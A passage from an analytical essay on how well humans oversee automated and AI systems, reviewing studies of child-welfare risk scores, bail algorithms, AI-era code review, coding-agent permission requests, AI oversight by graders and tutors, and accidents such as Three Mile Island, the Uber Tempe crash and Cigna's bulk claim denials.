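A hospital can also make alerts more forceful. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, across about 124,000 alerts at one hospital, the system stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54 percent of those that set off a warning and 1 percent of those that set off a reminder. These figures suggest that a reminder a doctor can ignore will have almost no effect, so there is little point in counting it as a safeguard. They don't show that doctors weighed the mandatory alerts more carefully, and some of the gap may exist because those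 alerts concerned more serious problems.

### Risk scores with a fault in them

The New York clinicians rejected nearly every drug alert. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more selective. Their job is much like that of a caseworker who sees a score of 17 out of 20 and has to decide whether to send someone to the house.

From August 2016, software gave most calls a score from 1 to 20. If it rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, though a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the software had scored some families as if parts of their history did not exist.

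De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using data on 11,802 calls from before and after the software arrived. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 should have been higher, workers chose to investigate almost 60 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for other calls with the same displayed scores. Workers were about equally likely to investigate families who should have had the mandatory label, however low the displayed score.

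The workers investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after they began using the software, but afterwards their choices matched the risk scores more closely. Among families who met the standard for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

Workers were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly showed the mandatory label, they overrode it 43 percent of the time. They overrode 34 percent of all mandatory labels, so their rate for the correct ones must have been a little under 34 percent. If overriding a wrong label counts as a hit and overriding a correct one as a false alarm, these rates show only a weak ability to tell wrong labels from right ones. That may be too harsh on the workers, because a family with a high risk score can still be the subject of a trivial complaint.

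De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the working software would have produced, which does not establish whether the score was wrong about the child. Their one independent check was whether the agency went on to provide services to the families it investigated. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, it did so for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15 percent of the others. The researchers had no such information about families who were not investigated.

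The workers protected many individual families from the fault, but they may not have noticed it. They could see the county's records, including the history that the software had lost, and they had heard the phone call. A worker who considered both the score and her own reading of the file would investigate more of the underrated families, even if she never suspected a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the glitch if the software had displayed the information behind each score.

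This still counts in favour of human review, and against Green's view that people cannot do the job. These workers had access to the original records and had learned to make decisions before there was any score, and reviewers may need both. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who joined later would do as well, but they cannot tell from their data.

### Judges who override a bail algorithm

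Bail decisions are a harder test of human review, because the algorithm was working as intended. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large city in the eastern United States between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, judges were to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

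The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. Angelova and colleagues had to solve two problems to find out whether these overrides helped. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one even if she is just as good at assessing people. And nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

To account for differences in leniency, they compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They could estimate how that algorithm would have performed because defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random. Suppose that, in a group the algorithm would release, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct from 14 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see 16 percent. Extending that trend to 100 percent suggests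 that releasing the whole group would lead to a misconduct rate of about 18 percent. Repeating this for groups defined by different cut-off scores gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each release rate.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. As about 83 percent of defendants were released, this comes to roughly 750 more defendants who missed court or were arrested again. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing whom to override at random.

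The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an office that only counted overrides could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more influenced by unrelated cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by about 12 percentage points.

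Angelova and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the judges beat the algorithm, but they say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify reliably how well each one performs. A court therefore could not safely use these estimates to choose the six or so judges who should be allowed to override the algorithm.

The method also assumes that judges are trying to do what the law says. A judge who cares far more about violence than about missed court appearances might look unskilled when she is pursuing a different goal. Angelova and colleagues checked this by counting only missed appearances, only new arrests and only new violent arrests, and got similar results each time. These checks do not fix the problem that arrests are an imperfect record of crime.

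The judges' working conditions help explain the result. Judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They therefore had little information that the algorithm did not, unlike the call workers in Pennsylvania, who had heard the call and could search the original records.

The two studies also applied different tests. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether call workers coped with a broken algorithm, while Angelova and colleagues asked whether judges improved on a working one. The call workers could fail the second test, or the judges could pass the first.

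Public pressure seems to change how often judges follow the algorithm without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to following the recommendations at their usual rate.

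Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. This may not be automation bias. Albright thinks recommendations may work partly by changing the consequences judges face for a decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who went against the algorithm's advice is in more trouble than one who can point to the recommendation. If she is right, training judges to trust their own judgement would not address this effect, because they may disagree with the algorithm and follow it anyway.

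### Code review when output doubles

Software companies provide the closest thing to an experiment on overload, because AI has rapidly increased the amount of code people must review. Developers propose changes in "pull requests", which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges them into the product. If a merged change causes trouble, someone can revert it.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

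| | Before the increase | After the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with a review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
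| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. Combined with the table, these figures suggest that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that she failed to read the code, since good code may need no comment. But the changes were also getting longer, so it would be odd if they needed so much less comment than before.

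The decline in human review looks more like overload than deference to AI, because all code got less attention as the volume grew. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those that the company labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and reviewers wrote about 9 percent more comments on them. The company also contributed to the decline when it began sending some code changes through AI review and automatic approval.

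Pull requests that received a written human review took longer to complete. Before the increase, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of work to the end of the process. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company shortened its overall delays by sending fewer changes through careful review.

Data from elsewhere are broadly consistent with those from the one company with unlimited AI budgets, which may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared after adjusting for who had contributed the code, so it may be due more to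 the people who use AI than to the code it writes. Review rates were lowest among the most heavily automated contributors, called "fleet operators" in the paper. Their rate fell below 30 percent, but it was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before the AI tools were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Developers who did not own the code they were changing got the fastest approvals, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments. Agents may get the easier tasks, so speed is weak evidence of careless review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar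 size by the same author, the AI-written ones spent about 20 percent longer in review.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

He and colleagues report that the merge rate stayed roughly flat and that reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A manager might take this as proof that the company needs less human review.

The merge rate is the share of proposed changes that pass review, so it doesn't show how good the review was. A company that approved everything would have a high merge rate. The rate also depends heavily on who submits the changes. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics mattered most to whether a project merged them, for both people and AI agents.

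Reverts are better evidence, since they happen after review. But the revert rate can stay steady while reviewing gets much worse. Suppose that 60 of every 1,000 changes used to be faulty, and reviewers caught 40 and let 20 through. If AI tools then halved the faulty changes to 30 and reviewers caught only 10 of them, 20 would still get through. The revert rate would not change, even though reviewers had gone from catching two-thirds of the faults to catching one-third. Automatic reviewers could also hide a decline in human reviewing by catching faults that people now miss.

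Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the change that caused it. A change that crashes the product is likely to be reverted within hours, but one that leaves a security hole or makes the code harder to maintain may stay for years. Even at a steady rate, failures increase when output doubles. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, and this increase will matter more to affected customers than the rate.

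The flat rates make it unlikely that human review was the only thing keeping large numbers of obviously broken changes out of the product, because cutting it back this far should then have led to a jump in reverts. He and colleagues also found that, once they compared AI-written changes with other changes, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage.

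### Permission requests from coding agents

Code review usually happens after the code is written. A coding agent can also ask its user to approve each file edit or command before carrying it out. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of these requests.

This approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and a user who read every one might approve just as many. But users have to click "yes" more than a dozen times for each "no", and Mitchell and colleagues say the likely result is "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Either fatigue or sensible trust could produce the same approval rate. In Yan's experiment, where the harmful requests were known, people who had to decide on every action still approved 40 percent of the overreaching ones.

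Users change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving steps in advance to watching and stepping in.

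This could be a good use of limited attention. Someone who no longer reads trivial requests may have more time for a command that matters. But the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users catch more errors. They may be giving the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often, or interrupting it to add a detail they forgot. Users who let the agent act without asking also have to interrupt it to stop actions they could previously have refused. And people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it before they became experienced, which would leave the more trusting users in the data.

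### Endoscopists without their AI

These records all show how people behave when they can see a machine's output. A study of endoscopists instead examined what happened without the machine, and it is among the few attempts to measure a loss of skill at work. Endoscopists use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

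Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the endoscopist used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop is too large to attribute easily to chance. Each endoscopist had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

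The usual interpretation is that the endoscopists had come to rely on the tool and searched less well without it. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Workload is one possible cause, since tired or hurried doctors may miss more, and the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

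The patients may have changed too. Nobody knows how many adenomas they had, so a fall in the number found could mean that doctors missed more or that there were fewer to find. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, which only partly addresses this. Even with AI, endoscopists in the second period found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since such tools are supposed to increase detection, this suggests that something besides lost skill was lowering the detection rate.

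Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. A change of habit seems more plausible to me than forgetting. For example, the doctors may have started to wait for a mark on the screen instead of searching every fold themselves.

That kind of lapse might be easy to reverse, but a doctor who searches less thoroughly would be just as likely to miss an adenoma that the AI did not mark.

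## What reviewers and their managers report

A log can record that a reviewer approved a change without comment, but not whether she was bored, rushed or sure the change was fine. Researchers have to ask reviewers about that, and few have. The most detailed accounts come from twelve graders, eight tutors, seventeen developers and ten managers.

### Graders who went on grading

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee a language model's grading of students' answers. They worked in groups of three, two groups from computer science and two from psychology, and had 20 minutes to check the points the model had given to 82 printed answers. Afterwards they discussed the task and designed a better interface on paper.

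Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, which was far too little time for this, and they found it frustrating. One psychologist said the answers looked like an exam, which brought back old grading habits.

After thinking it over, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They favoured unusual answers and those with no points or full points, because they expected the AI to do worst on them. They were guessing, because they had little information about where the AI went wrong. Participants also considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun.

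The kind of error reviewers looked for affected how they felt. One computer scientist looked for answers the AI had given too many points and felt bad about taking points away from students. Another in the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience. If an office lets reviewers choose what to check, they may favour errors whose correction helps someone and neglect the rest.

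Participants described feeling useless, bored, stressed and unsupported. They wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with others. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that an overseer would not feel obliged to regrade them all. That would make the job more manageable, but the AI's grade would stand for every answer nobody opened. Another idea was a "Board of Shame" for sharing funny or strange answers with other tutors.

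Faas and colleagues relate these wishes to SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Their advice to designers includes showing how certain the AI is about each type of exercise, and showing immediately how a change to the grading scheme affects everyone's results. They analysed what participants said and drew, not how many errors the participants caught, so it remains to be tested whether a more satisfying job would also produce better checking.

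### Tutors who could not see their effect

A second study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors for three months as they did oversight as part of their real job. They worked on a university statistics course that gave its 159 students an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

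Five conversations a week is a light load. Some tutors complained about long chats, but tutors generally found the demands manageable and had enough freedom in how they worked. They still described the task as boring, tedious and repetitive. One called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job is to help students.

The tutors also could not tell whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the comments had no effect for the first two months, and the team used them only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in week 9.

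Nobody had settled how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Without an agreed standard, nobody could calculate the tutors' hit rate, however carefully they read the chats.

In week 9 the researchers also added five features to the interface.

| Change | How the tutors responded |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | They valued the control, and it made the work more stimulating. |
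| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community. They had already been sharing anonymised chats privately. |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | They found it useful but wanted comments more often. |
| Messages to students | They used these mainly to intervene more directly. Students could not reply. |
| Saving a conversation for later | They said little about it, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues. |
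| The revised instructions for the assistant | They wanted their comments to change its behaviour continually. |

After these changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covers how well they understood the task and its effects. The tutors praised the sharing page, but seven of the eight rated the task's connection to other people the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page made tutors notice what was still missing. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, near the end of a busy term, and there was no comparison group, so the ratings are weak evidence about the effect of any single feature.

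Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface could not solve the tutors' main problem. An interface can show two tutors that they disagree, but someone in charge has to act on their comments and decide how the assistant should behave. That seems right, and it applies to any office that collects reviewers' corrections but doesn't change the software.

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's conversations, but this may weaken their oversight. A tutor who learns from the assistant how to explain statistics may come to judge it by its own standards, and so review it less independently.

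### Shortcuts that developers admit to

Software developers, unlike the tutors, can reject anything a coding agent produces. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, and thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

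Reviewers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and broke the job into pieces small enough to test. They rarely watched it work, and they relied on several shortcuts when they reviewed the result.

Some developers judged the agent's work by its plan. One read the plan and the outcome and did not care what the agent did "in between". Many relied on tests because test results are quicker to read than code. They also skimmed the agent's summaries and its stated reasons, looking for anything odd.

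When the material was unfamiliar, some developers trusted the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit" to them. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed.

Some of these shortcuts are riskier than others. A passing test is evidence about the code if the test is good. Several developers stated that condition themselves, so Dhanorkar and colleagues overstate when they say the developers treated passing tests as a guarantee. A plan is much weaker evidence because it was finished before the agent started work. Agreement between two agents means little if both tend to make the same mistake. The developer who was new to Go could read every line but couldn't recognise bad code.

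The developers did not read everything closely, because agents produce a great deal of code and people take longer to understand code they did not write. An agent may also change something else when it corrects a mistake, so the developer has to review the whole result again. Some still read and approved every line when other people's work depended on the code, but let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, which suggests that they adjusted their effort to the stakes.

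Dhanorkar and colleagues at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky or a way of coping, then settled on calling them imperfect but necessary for "good enough" review. The interviews explain why developers found the shortcuts necessary, but they can't establish that the review was good enough, because nobody checked which errors got through. Mitchell and colleagues cite these interviews to support their view that oversight degrades the overseer, but Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so the two papers are not fully independent.

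*Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Even so, they did not want constant interruptions. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

### Distrusting AI code without always checking it

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, ran a larger survey of more than 1,100 professional developers for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Of these, 96 percent did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). If everyone answered both questions, at least 48 percent did not fully trust the code but sometimes committed it unchecked.

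Sonar calls this a "critical disconnect", and it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The wording may exaggerate the gap. A developer who thinks 99 percent of the code works does not "fully" trust it, and one who checks 19 changes out of 20 does not "always" check. Both could be behaving sensibly if the unchecked changes are trivial. It would be more useful to ask how often developers expect an error and what share of changes they check.

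The survey also found that 38 percent thought AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's, which fits what developers said in the interviews.

"Checking" can mean anything from running the code to glancing at a summary. People can also misjudge how closely they looked, like the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared, and developers may not want to admit skipping checks. The share who always check carefully is therefore probably below 48 percent, though the survey cannot show by how much.

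### How managers define the job

The tutors and graders wanted someone to tell them what their task was, but managers may not agree on this either. For *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) interviewed ten managers in Spain between March and May 2023. They worked with AI systems in airlines, hotels, banks and shops, mostly for low-risk tasks such as setting prices. Some used "oversight" to mean making the decision, others to mean monitoring the system or handling exceptions. Salgado-Criado then introduced terms from control theory to give them a common vocabulary, which may have shaped some of their answers.

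He identifies five things that determine how managers set up the job:

- how much the decisions matter, singly or added together
- what the company wants the system to achieve
- how fast, complex and predictable the system is
- what skills the overseer needs
- the company's culture, including who answers for the result

Reviewers often cannot check every decision because there are too many, made too quickly. For example, a hotel chain's software may set a price every day for each room type and rate in each hotel, for every future date. A person looks only at the prices the system flags as exceptional, so nobody reviews a wrong price that looks ordinary.

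Managers also use oversight to pursue goals that the software leaves out. One retail director described an algorithm that maximises profit margins, although a store manager sometimes needs to clear old stock. An override log would need to record the reason for each price change to distinguish changes made to clear stock from corrections of errors.

In every company, a person had final responsibility for oversight, mainly because someone had to be accountable, which is a different reason from expecting that person to catch mistakes. Salgado-Criado warns against putting someone in the loop only to take responsibility, and Green makes a similar complaint about frontline workers taking the blame.

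When a system is new, overseers examine many individual cases, and once it proves reliable they move to overall figures. This can save time and may reveal faults that are hard to see in a single case, but Salgado-Criado warns that overseers may come to trust the system too much. Companies often judge analysts by business results, which also depend on competitors and the weather, so an analyst may get little credit for preventing a mistake.

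### Boredom, volume, authority or information

Bainbridge described monitoring an automatic plant as a job that could be both boring and responsible. The graders came closest to this, since they were bored but also worried about who should answer for a student's grade. The tutors were also bored but had hardly any power over the result. The developers had plenty of responsibility, but in these interviews they complained mostly about how much code there was and how little of it they understood.

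| Group | Main complaint | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Too little time, an unclear role and little information about the AI | A smaller, well-chosen set of answers and evidence of where the AI fails |
| Tutors | Repetitive work with no visible effect or agreed standard | A decision on how the assistant should behave, and action on their comments |
| Developers | Too much unfamiliar code and little insight into the agent | Smaller changes and independent tests |

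Boredom seems to depend on more than workload. The tutors were bored with five conversations a week. A retail analyst whom Salgado-Criado interviewed found the sales season fun but very stressful, because her decisions directly affected the business. Cutting the tutors' load to three conversations would not have increased the effect of their comments.

The reviewer's boredom also differs from the operator's. An operator may be bored because nothing happens for hours, whereas the tutors were bored by repetition. Bainbridge's remedy of running the plant by hand would not address this repetition. The tutors suggested grouping similar chats so that they could comment once on a recurring problem.

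None of these groups closely resembles a caseworker who reviews risk scores all day. The graders volunteered for a short exercise, and Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users of agents. The tutors had to review as part of their job, but they spent most of their working time teaching. Part-time oversight may be the usual arrangement. Boston 25 News' *Most workers say getting good work from AI takes as much effort* reports a survey by the business publication Founder Reports of 2,052 American workers who use AI at least weekly. Just under a third spent three hours a week or more instructing AI, checking its work and fixing it. Faas and colleagues suspect that the tutors minded the lack of contact with students less at first because they got enough of it in the rest of their job. A full-time reviewer would not have that other contact.

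## Accident investigations and case reports

The graders, tutors and developers in those interviews described routine work. Accident investigators study failures of oversight, and they can often reconstruct what a person saw and did moment by moment. The best accounts of operators come from official inquiries, which can draw on data recorders and testimony, while the best accounts of reviewers come mostly from journalists, leaked documents and anonymous insiders.

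### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened because the pressure in the cooling system had risen. It should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed, and the leak went on for more than two hours.

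The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* describes a second mistake that did more damage. An emergency system had automatically started pumping water into the reactor. The operators, who were used to keeping the water in one tank at a set level, feared that the whole system was filling up and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. If they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. Instead, the metal casing on around 90 percent of the fuel rods failed.

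The Kemeny Commission found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off their scales, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and then jammed. A shift supervisor told the commission that even in normal operation there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit, so an operator could not treat a lit alarm as a sign of trouble.

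Overload explains only part of the accident, because the operators had time and their two worst mistakes involved information they had looked at. They took an indicator light to mean more than it did, which is closer to automation bias, and they followed their training about the water level. With fewer alarms they might have noticed other signs of the leak, but they would still have been wrong about when to cut back the pumps.

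The Commission blamed human, institutional and mechanical failures. It found that the operators had turned what should have been a minor incident into a serious accident, for reasons that included deficient training, inadequate emergency procedures and a control room not designed for handling accidents.

The strongest evidence that the operators were not simply careless is that a crew at another plant had already made the same mistake. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there also interfered wrongly with the emergency pumps. This suggests that training or instruments had led both crews into the mistake. There was no serious harm at Davis-Besse because the plant was running at only 9 percent of its power and closing a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and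 the regulator both investigated the incident, but neither told other plants what operators should do in that situation.

### The test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The timeline below comes from its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

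| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and loses track of her movement each time | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds off braking for one second | Is looking down |
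| 1 | Is still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The operator could have seen Herzberg, because streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to brake or steer. The range is wide because the car was leaving a bend when its sensors first detected her, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane.

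Only an operator who was already watching the road could have used those seconds. One who waited for the car's alert would have had a fifth of a second to react. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and the car gave the operator no warning during the delay.

Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two could interfere with each other. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse.

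The operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or almost 11 minutes, looking down towards where she had put her phone. According to records, a television programme was streaming to the phone throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at work messages on a different phone, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

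The Uber operator was working alone in a self-driving car that usually worked well. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Until about five months before the crash, each car had also carried a second person, who logged unusual events. Uber gave that task to the operator after installing a tablet that made logging easier. The change allowed Uber to run more cars, but it also removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or seen a colleague using her phone. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

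The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

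The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. That is plausible, since in experiments people monitor a consistently reliable machine poorly when they have another task, but one crash cannot establish it. People also look at their phones in ordinary cars, and this operator had put hers in place before the drive began. The investigation gives much firmer evidence that once she was distracted, nothing else in the car or at the company was likely to prevent the crash.

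When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it put two people in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. If an operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and sent a report to a supervisor.

### Cigna's refusals in bulk

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused claims without opening the patient's file. Software called PxDx compared the treatment on each bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination was not on Cigna's list of acceptable pairs, the claim went to a company doctor, who could refuse it and many others in a batch with an electronic signature.

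Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the refusals took about 100 hours in total. The claim count and average time come from internal company documents, including a spreadsheet of the number of cases each doctor handled. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that these cases were refusals. One of them described a faster pace of 50 claims in ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. Both figures could be right if the average includes time between batches.

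According to former employees, Cigna's doctors did not see patient records when they reviewed claims. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's gender. No doctor could have judged from this whether a treatment was necessary, even with more time.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created Cigna's system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims it listed. It would therefore be misleading to call the doctors in the process overloaded or too deferential to the software. In Muney's view, the list picked out claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and checking each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. Cigna had previously paid many small bills without review because a review cost more than the bill, and the software let it refuse them without review instead. Many states require a doctor to review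 a claim before an insurer refuses it for medical reasons, which probably explains why the process included a doctor.

At least one of the refusals was wrong. Cigna declined to pay $350 for a blood test, calling it "not medically necessary", although the test had confirmed that the patient lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor looked at the medical record and found that the test had been justified.

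Cigna told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching software that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive treatments, and denied that it was artificial intelligence or an algorithm. It added that because the review took place after treatment, nobody was denied care.

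That last point is fair, though a patient who has to pay $350 is still worse off. The point about artificial intelligence matters less, because a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and a doctor who signs off on its results has the same job as any other reviewer of algorithmic output.

Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that the story led state insurance commissioners and members of Congress to raise concerns. Patients also sued. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed and dismissed their claims for denied benefits, but allowed them to rewrite those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025).

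InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also accepted Cigna's argument that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Evidently it can be hard for a patient to show what kind of review her claim received. The case was still open in August 2026, when a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient, leaving two.

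### The Israeli army and Lavender

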